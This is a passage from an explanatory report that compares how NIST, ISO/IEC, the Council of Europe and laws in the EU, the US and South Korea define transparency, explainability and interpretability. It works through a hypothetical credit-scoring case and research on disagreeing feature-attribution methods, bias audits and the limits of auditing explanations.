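The change to NIST's definition of explainability is harder to welcome. The draft defined it as the user's perception of how the model works, for example what output to expect for a given input. Researchers can test that by asking people to predict the model's scores for some applications, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with apartment prices. The 2023 version defined explainability as a "representation of the mechanisms", which a company can produce even if nobody learns from it. NIST still recommends descriptions that suit the user's role,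 knowledge and skill, but as advice about managing risk, not as part of the definition.

Some people who apply NIST's framework don't keep its distinctions. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting the framework to Canada, attributes to NIST a one-sentence definition about stakeholders being able to understand a system's "logic and outputs", which doesn't separate mechanisms from meaning. It then distinguishes global interpretability, for the model's overall behaviour, from local interpretability, for individual decisions. A Canadian organisation may find this distinction more useful, since the duties listed in the proposal include respecting Quebec's right to information about the factors that led to a decision.

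NIST has announced that it is revising version 1.0 of the framework, so its definitions may change again.

### ISO and IEC: one umbrella term

ISO and IEC initially left out interpretability. The table of contents of their 2022 vocabulary lists clauses on explainability and transparency, but none on interpretability. Other bodies tried to define the term. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, proposed defining interpretability as how easily a stakeholder can understand a system's objective, the reasons for its behaviour, whether it is working as it should, and how different inputs could lead to different outcomes. This definition would combine NIST's definitions of interpretability and explainability and add counterfactuals.

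TS 6254 has "explainability and interpretability" in its title but uses "explainability" to cover both. ISO/IEC acknowledges that some people call the same concept "interpretability" and use "explainability" differently, but declines to make that distinction. Its stated reason is that regulations use various labels, and the specification is supposed to help people comply whatever the label is. This approach suits a developer who wants a catalogue of methods better than a lawyer who has to decide which of those methods a particular law requires.

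The umbrella term doesn't cover transparency, which is defined separately. Under ISO/IEC 22989, a system is transparent if appropriate information about it is "made available" to relevant stakeholders. TS 6254 uses "communicated" instead. The final draft of a related standard, ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), refers to stakeholders who "receive" information. If Ana's lender put its formula on an obscure page of its website, it would have made the formula available, but it probably wouldn't have communicated it, and Ana would not have received it.

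The definition of explainability also changed. The 2022 vocabulary defines it as a system's ability to *express* the important factors behind its results. TS 6254 requires only that an audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour, which, according to a note, includes enabling people to make their own interpretations. The lender's formula doesn't itself express why Ana was refused, but an analyst can work out the reasons from it, so it fits the newer definition better.

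TS 6254 is the most precise of the six texts, except on the umbrella term. Its definitions of global, local and post hoc explanations agree with the working vocabulary. Its definition of intrinsic interpretability requires the structure to be both accessible and intelligible, and ISO/IEC notes that millions of parameters are usually not intelligible.

The specification also separates two meanings of "black box". A "closed box" is a system or model that gives people access only to its outputs. An "opaque box" is one without intrinsic interpretability. If the lender keeps its formula secret, the model is closed to Ana but not opaque, and the lender could open it by publishing two lines of arithmetic. A neural network with published weights is opaque but not closed. These definitions express Burrell's distinction between secrecy and complexity in terms that people could put into a contract.

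TS 6254's definition of an explanation could cause problems because it covers both rationales and justifications. A rationale is the information a decision was actually based on, or the analysis of that information. A justification only has to be sufficient for choosing the decision, "without assumption on the set of causes" that affected the system. ISO/IEC also accepts that explanations for end users can put ease of understanding and what users can control ahead of faithfulness.

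The letter about Ana's dependence on credit could arguably count as a justification, but it would not satisfy the GDPR. A lender that follows the specification to comply with European law should therefore give applicants rationales.

The specification does have a way to catch bad explanations. It defines "behavioural accuracy" as how well the outcomes to which an explanation leads match the system's actual decisions. A reader might take the letter to mean that the lender refuses people with long credit histories and approves everyone else. That rule gives the right result for only four of the eight possible applicants, no better than random guessing would do on average.

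### California, South Korea and Colorado

Some recent laws use the same words for duties that none of the six texts would lead a reader to expect.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models that take an exceptional amount of computing power to train, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. They must also publish a report when they release a new model. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office.

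Under SB 53, transparency means that the public can read a company's safety plans, although the company may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information. A company can comply in full without explaining any of its model's outputs or making the model easier to understand. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company follows its framework. This resembles a faithfulness requirement, except that the published account must match what the company does rather than what the model computes.

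South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its article on transparency requires businesses to tell users in advance that a product or service relies on generative or "high-impact" AI, and to label generated content. High-impact AI includes systems for screening loans, so a Korean version of Ana's lender could meet its transparency duty with a one-line notice on the application form.

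A separate article of the Korean act requires operators of high-impact AI to have a plan for explaining the system's final results, the main criteria behind them and an overview of the training data, as far as this is technically feasible. The results and criteria could give Ana most of what she needs. But a lender with an opaque model might argue that explaining its results isn't feasible. That argument would not help it much under the GDPR.

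Colorado's legislature passed its AI law in 2024 and in 2025 postponed its start to 30 June 2026, and lawmakers have repeatedly tried to rewrite it. The 2024 text is therefore a better guide to how its drafters thought about explanation than to a Colorado lender's current duties to its customers.

That text requires a deployer that uses a high-risk system for an adverse decision to give the consumer a statement of the principal reasons, including how and to what degree the AI system contributed, and the type and source of the data it used. The consumer can also correct wrong data and appeal. The statement is a local explanation of both the system and the decision, though the provision doesn't use the word "explainability". Older federal law already required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but Ana would have learned more from an account of the system's role and the sources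 of its data.

The 2024 text also gave NIST's voluntary framework some legal weight. A company that found and corrected a violation could defend itself partly by showing that it followed the framework. NIST's definition of interpretability could therefore matter in a dispute with the state's attorney general, even though NIST has no power to regulate lenders.

### Is the lending model interpretable?

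Suppose a bank wants to buy the lender's scoring system, and its standard contract requires AI systems to be "interpretable". The contract doesn't define the word. The bank's lawyers could take a definition from TS 6254, NIST or the Council of Europe, and the result would depend on which they chose:

| What the lender offers | TS 6254 (intrinsic interpretability) | NIST | Council of Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
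| The formula, which staff can read and applicants never see | Yes | No | Not for applicants |
| The same secret formula, with letters that tell applicants how many past borrowers with their score repaid | Yes | Yes | Not for applicants |
| A model with 250 decision trees instead of the formula, and the same letters | No | Yes | No |
| A published formula with a plain account of the district rule, but nothing about what a score indicates | Yes | No | Yes |

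Under TS 6254, only the form of the model matters, so the letters make no difference. The Council of Europe's explanatory report concerns whether experts and non-experts can understand how the system reaches its decisions, which an applicant can't do if the formula is secret. NIST's definition concerns the meaning of the output, which the letters explain even when nobody can follow the model.

In the last case, the offer fails under NIST's definition alone. The bank's lawyers could reach a different result by relying on NIST's question "why" instead, because the account of the district rule does explain why Ana scored 40. Only this offer, of the four, would tell Ana that her address made her long credit history count against her.

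## Meeting a duty with the wrong kind of explanation

The bank that buys a lender's model, the authority that inspects it and the applicant whom the lender refused have rights to different information. A lender that treats transparency, explainability and interpretability as a single requirement may send the same document to everyone who asks. Even if the document is accurate, it can meet the lender's duty to one of them and not its duty to another.

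### Four easy mistakes

Suppose Ana asks the lender why it refused her, and it sends her the model card. She had a right to the reasons for one decision, but she got general documentation. Dun & Bradstreet made this kind of mistake when it stated that it gave certain data "equal weighting". The mistake is easy to make because people in the same company use "explanation" to mean different things. Asghari, Birner and colleagues (2022) describe a gap between how developers and legal experts define explanations, with developers wanting statements that help them understand and debug their models. A compliance officer who asks the developers for "the explanation" may therefore get an account of the model and forward it to a customer.

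A provider could make the reverse mistake by filling the AI Act's technical file with explanations of single decisions. Outside the district, the lending model refuses only applicants who have neither a steady job nor a long credit history. They would all get the same letter: "You would have been approved with a steady job or a long credit history." An authority that read a thousand of these letters would conclude that a long history helps, and would not learn that it counts against people in the district. Choosing cases at random would make the file less misleading, but the authority would still have to work out the system's general logic, which the provider is supposed to describe.

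A company may also offer a notice as an explanation. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that screen job seekers with an AI tool to tell them so. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich, 2022) says that employers must also disclose which "qualifications or characteristics" the tool used. A rejected candidate then knows what the tool looked at, but not whether any of it helped or hurt. The equivalent for Ana would be a statement that the lender scores applicants on employment, credit history and address. Like a model card, that statement would be the same whether the lender approved or refused her.

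The last mistake is to explain the model when the human procedure around it mattered more. Bell and colleagues describe a system at Portugal's national employment agency that rates people's risk of long-term unemployment as low, medium or high. It uses their age, profession and time out of work, along with economic data. Job counsellors then decide whether to offer someone retraining, help with a CV or training in job search. Someone who wants to know why she got help with her CV instead of retraining would learn little from an explanation of her risk score, because a counsellor made that choice.

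The same could happen at the lender. If an applicant's score of 60 favoured approval but a loan officer refused her anyway, explaining the score would not explain the refusal. Asghari and colleagues report that domain experts want explanations to cover the people and organisation around a system as well as its technology. Article 86 of the AI Act partly requires this, because the explanation must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure.

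### Specific reasons in US credit law

American lenders had to give reasons for refusals long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, and its detailed rules in Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must send an "adverse action notice" with specific, principal reasons. Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications Based on AI* (2023) quotes the regulation's official text, which requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

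In the working vocabulary, this is a duty to give a faithful local explanation. It doesn't require an interpretable model or a global explanation of the model. Bankers Compliance's *CFPB Issues Adverse Action Circular* notes that, under Regulation B, a lender can't just cite its internal standards or policies, or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. So if Ana's lender were American, it couldn't tell her only that she scored 40 and needed 60.

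Lenders usually express the reasons in standard phrases. Bell and colleagues give an example from a list of numbered codes: "Too many recently opened accounts with balances." Regulation B's sample form lists 23 reasons and leaves space for another, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The form is convenient, but its drafters had conventional reasons for refusal in mind, such as "limited credit experience" and "length of residence". Both would be false for Ana, who has a long credit history and whose score doesn't depend on how long she has lived anywhere.

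The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed complex models in two circulars. In one, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), it said that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) concluded from this that a lender can't defend itself by arguing that it doesn't understand its own methods.

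In *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), the CFPB took the position that lenders can't rely on the checklist of sample reasons if those reasons don't accurately and specifically identify why they refused someone. The law firm Adams and Reese quotes the bureau's warning to lenders who "simply select the closest factors from the checklist". In an example reported by BH Law PLLC, a model refuses an applicant because of their profession. Giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even though the profession may well have counted because it predicts income.

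This example shows how a lender can turn a faithful explanation into an unfaithful one without meaning to deceive. Its staff see an odd reason, guess at a sensible one behind it and write that down instead. The applicant might then send proof of a higher income, which wouldn't change a decision based on profession.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day, according to SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives three general reasons. The bureau wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, it was cutting back its enforcement, and it didn't think reliance on non-binding guidance justified keeping it. The bureau did not specifically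 criticise either circular. It said the withdrawal was not necessarily final and that it would not prioritise enforcement against companies that departed from the withdrawn guidance.

NCLC (2025), an American centre for consumer law, points out that the withdrawal didn't change ECOA, Regulation B or the official interpretations published with the regulation. Lawyers can still put the circulars' reasoning to a court, which will accept it if it is the best reading of the law. NCLC writes for lawyers who represent consumers, but it seems right about this, because the duty to describe the factors "actually considered or scored" never depended on the circulars. A lender that took the withdrawal as permission to pick the closest reason on a checklist would still be taking a legal risk, even though the bureau itself was less likely to take action.

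### Reasons that are accurate but make no sense

A lender may be accurate in giving "your profession" as the reason for refusing a loan, but the applicant could fairly ask what it has to do with repayment. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) separates two problems that critics of unexplainable models tend to treat as one. A model is *inscrutable* if its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that people can't understand them. It is *nonintuitive* if people can understand the rules but can't see why the statistical relationships behind them should exist.

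Either problem can occur without the other. The lending model isn't inscrutable, since following it requires only addition, but its treatment of credit history is very nonintuitive. The payment-fraud model is inscrutable, though an analyst may find it sensible to treat a large payment from a new device as suspicious.

Regulation B deals mostly with inscrutability. Its official interpretations require a lender to disclose the actual reason for a refusal, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. An American lender could therefore comply by telling Ana that it refused her because she has a long credit history and lives in the district. She would know the reasons but still not understand why any lender would base a decision on them.

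Selbst and Barocas argue that a description of a model's rules is often not enough to judge whether the rules are justified, because people usually judge by intuition, which fails when a relationship is unfamiliar. They want developers to document how and why they built the model as they did. In Ana's case, this documentation might show who decided to include addresses and whether anyone noticed that the effect of credit history reverses at the district boundary. The AI Act's technical file must describe the main design choices, but it goes to authorities and not to her.

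A lender that confuses the two problems can spend money on the wrong remedy. If customers complain that the reasons they receive make no sense, replacing a complicated model with a simpler one may produce reasons that are easier to read but still make no sense. Keeping the model and sending more intuitive reasons is worse, because those reasons may be false.

### Choosing between correct explanations

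Even an honest lender with a simple model has some choice of which reasons to give. Regulation B's official interpretations don't prescribe one method for selecting the principal reasons from a credit score. In one acceptable method, the lender takes the applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, calculates their average points for each factor, and picks the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below the average.

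In the lending model, three of the eight kinds of applicant score exactly 60 and none scores slightly more. Ana's points for each factor depend on how the lender writes its formula. The usual version takes 20 points off for her long credit history, but the lender could also write the same model as

40 + 20S + 20H − 40HD

so that a long history always adds 20 points, and having one in the district costs 40. If the lender attributes that last term to the district, the two versions give different reasons:

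| Factor | Ana's points, usual version | Average of those who scored 60 | Ana's points, rewritten version | Average of those who scored 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 20 | 13.3 | 20 | 13.3 |
| Credit history | −20 | 6.7 | 20 | 6.7 |
| District | No separate points | No separate points | −40 | 0 |
| Reason for the letter | Credit history | | District | |

Both versions give every applicant the same score, and both calculations are correct. The official interpretations also forbid a lender from leaving out any principal reason, so the lender should name both credit history and district. But a lender that would rather not mention the district could produce a defensible calculation that omits it. An interpretable model makes the omission easier to detect but doesn't prevent it.

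With larger models, the choice is usually between software tools. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) investigated how often feature-attribution methods disagree about the same prediction. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Almost all of them (22) almost always used several methods on one prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One data scientist recalled a loan refusal where one method showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against.

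From the interviews, Krishna and colleagues derived six measures of agreement. The simplest, feature agreement, takes the *k* most important features according to each of two explanations and calculates the share they have in common:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-*k* lists) / *k*

Rank agreement is stricter because it counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. If one method ranked Ana's district first and her credit history second, and another reversed the order, feature agreement for the top two would be 1 and rank agreement would be 0. Other measures check whether the methods agree that a feature helped or hurt.

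They then applied six popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four datasets:

| Dataset | What the models predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 7 features | Whether a defendant's risk score is high | For a neural network, 10 of 15 pairs of methods ranked features in partly opposite orders for several defendants |
| German Credit, 20 features | Whether a loan applicant is a high credit risk | Generally more disagreement than on COMPAS |
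| News articles | The topic of a sentence | Rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs |
| Photographs | The object shown | Strong agreement between LIME and SHAP on patches of an image (rank correlation 0.90), almost none between some other methods on single pixels (0.001) |

Disagreement tended to increase with the number of features and the complexity of the model, which is a problem for lenders, who often have far more than 20 features. But the methods define importance differently, as Ana's Shapley values and her local formula do, so two of them can disagree and both be correct by their own definitions. The disagreement therefore doesn't prove that most of the explanations were wrong. Krishna and colleagues measured only whether methods agreed, not which of them was faithful.

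They also asked 25 people, about half of them academics, to compare pairs of explanations of a neural network's COMPAS predictions. In 68% of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw any disagreement and had to choose one to rely on, they chose SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and a method called Gradient×Input in 7%. A third of their reasons concerned a method's general merits, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Almost as often, they chose an explanation because it matched their intuition, which is a poor test when the model itself may be nonintuitive.

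Of the fourteen participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb to settle them, five had no way to do so, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. The sample is small, but a company that relied on people like the other twelve would struggle to defend its choice of method to a regulator.

Bordt and colleagues, in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), examine cases where the parties' interests conflict. A lender, for example, wants an accurate model and explanations that neither the applicant nor an examiner can contest. Bordt and colleagues argue that no uniquely correct explanation exists, even if everyone considers only the information the model has. The lender can therefore find an explanation that suits it without tampering with the software.

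*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes one possible reply, which is to train models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. A lender would then have fewer conflicting explanations to choose from. But two methods can agree and both be misleading, and a lender could end up training its model to look consistent under the tools the examiner prefers.

Another answer is to ask for statements that someone can check. An examiner with access to the lender's system can test whether Ana would have scored 60 with a short credit history, whichever method produced the statement. Such checks rule out false explanations but not selective ones, since Ana's letter can be true and still omit the district.

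A rule could also require a lender to choose its explanation method before making any decisions, record the reasons for that choice, and use the method for everyone. The lender could then no longer pick a convenient explanation for each complaint. It could still pick the method that made its refusals look best overall, so an authority would need to review the choice. Regulation B's official interpretations partly address this by describing acceptable methods, but the description still allows different reasons when factors interact, as the lending model shows.

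The argument is also weaker where nobody has a reason to mislead. A developer looking for faults in a model can try several methods and investigate further when they disagree.

### Does research connect the law with the methods?

A company may not be able to avoid these mistakes by looking up which method satisfies which law. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) compared the requirements of several fields of European and German law, including data protection, company directors' duties and product liability. They concluded that each field needs explanations with different properties and that existing methods don't fully meet the requirements of any field. The methods' main weaknesses were in the correctness of their explanations and in estimating how confident anyone can be in them.

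Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber have since systematically reviewed research meant to connect law with explanation methods. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), they found that this research mostly fails to connect the two. A paper that cites the GDPR and then recommends a popular method may therefore be weak support for a company's compliance.

Experiments with legal experts support the same conclusion. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2026) showed experts explanations of automated decisions and found that the explanations were hard to understand and lacked information. They also discuss how the organisation giving an explanation and the person receiving it have different interests, a problem close to Bordt and colleagues' concern.

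Part of the difficulty may be that most methods do only one of the two tasks an explanation requires. Sovrano and colleagues distinguish between methods that extract information from an opaque model and methods that organise this information in a form its readers can use. SHAP is an extraction method, so if the lender sent Ana a chart of her Shapley values, it would leave the organising to her. Someone still has to work out which values matter for her refusal, relate them to the pass mark and write the result in plain words, and they can make mistakes at each stage.

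Better letters wouldn't satisfy everyone either. Graziani and colleagues cite Edwards and Veale's observation that people who ask for an explanation often want the decision not to have happened. If Ana objects to the lender using her address at all, she needs a way to challenge the rule as much as she needs an accurate account of it.

### Reading a duty too strictly

Companies can also make the opposite mistake and give up useful models that the law allows. Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022) presented the 2022 circular as confirming limits on black-box models under ECOA. The circular was about algorithms that prevent a lender from accurately identifying its reasons, but a cautious lender could take this description as a ban on the broader group of models that its staff can't follow. A lender whose model has 250 decision trees may be unable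 to follow them all but still able to establish which facts led to a refusal by changing the applicant's facts and running the model again.

A lender in Europe could make the same error by reading the AI Act's requirement for interpretable output as a requirement for an interpretable model, or by thinking that the GDPR requires it to hand over its algorithm.

Supervisors can cause this problem themselves. In 2025 the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, published *Managing explanations* by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues. The paper examines how financial supervisors deal with explainability, which they do mainly through guidelines on model risk management, the checks that a bank is expected to run on its models. These guidelines seldom discuss explainability at length, but banks need a good deal of it to meet the requirements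 on documentation, validation and independent review. Complex AI models may be unable to meet them, and the available explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors may need to accept less explainability in return for better performance, provided that banks assess and manage the risks. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, a supervisor could use safeguards that don't depend on anyone understanding the model. It could allow complex AI only for certain kinds of risk, and could also set an output floor, which limits how far the model can reduce the required capital.

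This approach works better for some duties than for others. If a bank uses an opaque model to estimate total losses on its loans, a supervisor can compare the estimates with the actual losses and require extra capital in case the estimates are wrong. No comparable check would help a refused applicant such as Ana, because a lender's overall results don't explain why it refused her. She has a right to know the reason however well the model performs.

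The argument also assumes that complex models do perform better, which Rudin disputes for the kind of data that lenders have. The models that Krishna and colleagues trained for their own experiments don't show much of an advantage:

| Model | Accuracy on COMPAS | Accuracy on German Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 74% |
| Boosted trees | 83% | 69% |
| Random forest (many trees averaged) | 82% | 75% |
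| Neural network | 84% | 70% |

The models weren't meant to be the best possible of each kind, and the German Credit figures come from only 200 test applicants, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Still, a lender with data like these would lose little predictive performance by choosing logistic regression, but one with millions of customers and much richer data might lose more.

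## What an auditor can conclude from each kind of information

An auditor usually has to judge a system from whatever the company provides, which may be documents and logs, explanations of single decisions, summaries of the whole model, or access to the model itself. An auditor of Ana's lender might want to know whether its records are accurate, why it refused a particular person, whether it treats groups of applicants equally, and how its model would treat applicants unlike any it has scored. The auditor would need more than one kind of evidence to answer all of these questions.

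| Evidence | Accuracy of records | Reasons in one case | Equal treatment of groups | Behaviour on untested inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and logs | Partly, if the auditor can compare them with outside sources | Only with both the log entry and the formula | Only if the logs cover everyone and show who belongs to which group | Only if the description of the model is correct and complete |
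| Explanations of single decisions | No, though they may show which facts the lender used | Yes, if they are faithful | No | Rarely |
| Global summaries | No | No | Yes for outcomes, but not for what caused them | Only on average |
| Direct access to the model | No | Yes, for the model's part in the decision | Yes, with a realistic set of applicants | Yes for any input the auditor tries, and for others if the auditor can follow the model |

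With the formula and the log entry for Ana's application, an auditor can recalculate her score and confirm that the lender used the right version of its model. But if the entry contains an old address, the calculation will reproduce the mistake. Querying the model repeatedly won't reveal the error either, because the model uses whatever address it is given. To find the error, the auditor has to ask Ana or check another source, such as a population register.

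An auditor can't tell from the lender's refusal letters how it treats the district as a group. If the eight kinds of applicant are equally common, three of every four letters go to addresses in the district. That share would also result if the lender refused everyone at the same rate and three quarters of its applicants lived there.

With direct access, an auditor needs only eight queries to reconstruct the whole lending model. The auditor can then see that changing the district alone reverses the decision for all applicants with a long credit history and for no others. Reconstructing a realistic model this way is much harder. If the payment-fraud model's 87 inputs were all yes-or-no facts, there would be about 1.5 × 10²⁶ possible combinations, and an auditor would have to decide which few to try.

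### Approval rates and the four-fifths benchmark

To compare groups, an auditor can calculate the impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The lender approves 25% of applicants inside the district and 75% of those outside it:

impact ratio = 25% / 75% = 0.33

In US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. This benchmark doesn't determine whether a European lender has broken the law, but a ratio of 0.33 is low enough that an auditor should ask the lender to justify it.

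The calculation needs only each applicant's group and the lender's decision, so it works for any model, however opaque. But like a chart of average effects, it can miss what happens to credit history:

| Applicants | Approved with a short history | Approved with a long history | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Outside the district | 50% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Inside the district | 50% | 0% | 0 |

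An auditor who calculated only the first row would find perfect equality, although no one in the district who has a long credit history can get a loan.

An auditor also can't tell from a low ratio what caused it. Suppose the lender removed the district from its formula and scored everyone as 40 + 20S + 20H, but nobody in the district had a steady job. It would then approve 50% of applicants there and 75% elsewhere, for a ratio of 0.67, which is still below the benchmark. An auditor could distinguish this case from the original one by changing only the address on some applications and scoring them again.

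### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an audit of outcomes as well as notices about automated hiring tools. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes it as one of the first laws in the world to require independent bias audits of algorithmic systems. According to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*, employers must commission an audit every year, post a summary on their website and give candidates at least ten business days' notice. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

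The audit reports impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. It doesn't have to explain how the tool works or why it rejected anyone, and the law doesn't set a minimum ratio. A rejected candidate can learn that the tool selects women less often than men, but not whether this affected her own application.

If an employer used the lender's formula to screen job seekers, the audit would not include a ratio for the district. The district's effect would appear only if members of some ethnic group were more likely to live there. Suppose 80% of one group's applicants and 20% of another's live in the district, and the two groups have similar jobs and credit histories. The employer would select 35% of the first group and 65% of the second, a ratio of 0.54. If the shares were 60% and 40%, it would select 45% and 55%, and the ratio of 0.82 would be above the benchmark. The formula is the same in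 both cases, so the audit result depends on where applicants live as well as on the formula.

The law also depends on employers admitting that they use such tools. In December 2025 New York State's Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city department that enforces it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit found enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches that the department had missed, while the department had found one.

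These were only potential breaches, and 32 companies can't represent all the city's employers. But the result shows that an official finding of compliance may be weak evidence that a company complies. The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. An inspector who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company is breaking the law or has no such tool. The department has accepted most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, and Timko and Schmidt expect stronger and more structured enforcement in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

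### Can outsiders check explanations?

Suppose a group of applicants, perhaps helped by a charity, collects thousands of decisions and the explanations that came with them. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) investigates whether anyone could use such a collection to tell if the explanations are true.

In their framework, a local explanation consists of a region around one case and a simple rule that is supposed to hold there. The auditor receives *n* cases drawn at random from the population, the model's decision on each, and an explanation for each. The auditor can't choose the cases or look inside the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg then define:

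- *Local loss* is the share of cases in an explanation's region where the simple rule and the model disagree.
- *Explainability loss* is the share of all cases whose local loss is at least some threshold, γ.
- *Locality*, λ, is the share of the population that falls in the smallest region used by any of the explanations.

The auditor has to estimate the explainability loss, which is easy if the regions are large. For example, the lender could explain Ana's refusal with the rule "We refuse everyone in the district who has a long credit history." A quarter of all applicants meet that description, so a sample of 100 should contain about 25 of them. If the lender had approved any of these people, the auditor would know the explanation was false.

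Now suppose a rule covers only applicants whose income, debts and age are almost identical to Ana's, and that only one applicant in a million falls into this region. A sample of a million decisions would on average contain one such person. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With many fewer, every auditing method has some model and set of explanations for which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. They also give a method that succeeds with a number of cases on the order of

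1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

where ε₁ and ε₂ are the errors that the auditor will tolerate in the threshold and in the final estimate. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

Very small regions can be unavoidable when a model has many inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example with data on three nested spheres, where the model gives points on the middle sphere a different answer from points on the other two. Any weighted-sum explanation of a case on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of the region it applies to or covers at most a fraction 3^(1 − d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that fraction is less than one in a billion.

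Günther and colleagues showed that a local explanation often reveals almost nothing about other cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg showed that an outsider needs some of those cases just to check whether the explanation is true. They conclude that applicants who pool their letters can't guarantee that a complex model deserves trust, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. They add that an explanation can pass their test and still mislead.

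The result doesn't cover Shapley values, which don't come with a region, and the proof that auditing is hard requires at least one input that varies continuously. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that auditors can check the short rules that Anchors produces for tables with few inputs. The difficulty comes largely from the random sample. An auditor who could submit invented applications could submit a thousand almost identical to Ana's instead of waiting for similar people to apply. That would require the lender's cooperation, but not a copy of its model.

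### What feature attributions leave open

Shapley values also have problems. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether feature attributions can show how a model would respond to small changes to one case. For example, does income affect this applicant's score, and would a higher income raise or lower it?

The paper's main theorem concerns attribution methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output over a comparison group. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would have had on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties.

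Consider any rule for deciding from the attributions which of two behaviours the model has near the case. Its specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it when the second is true. Both chances refer to the worst case among the possible models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

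Someone who ignored the attributions and tossed a coin would score 0.5 on each, so no rule for reading the attributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

Suppose, for example, that a lender scores people only on income, and an applicant scores 40 when the average is 50. Because income is the only input, completeness requires its attribution to be −10, the difference between her score and the average. It is therefore −10 whether a slightly higher income would raise her score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

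The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around the case, with some of the comparison group falling outside the range the auditor is asking about. The lending model doesn't satisfy this assumption because its three inputs are yes-or-no. Second, the class of possible models must be flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question near the case with different behaviour farther away. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough. Plain weighted sums aren't, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions can fail even for very simple functions when inputs are correlated, although attributions to groups of inputs can still succeed.

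Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case theorem doesn't prove that attributions usually fail in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit approvals, and tested whether attributions revealed whether the model was sensitive to an input and in which direction that input affected the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

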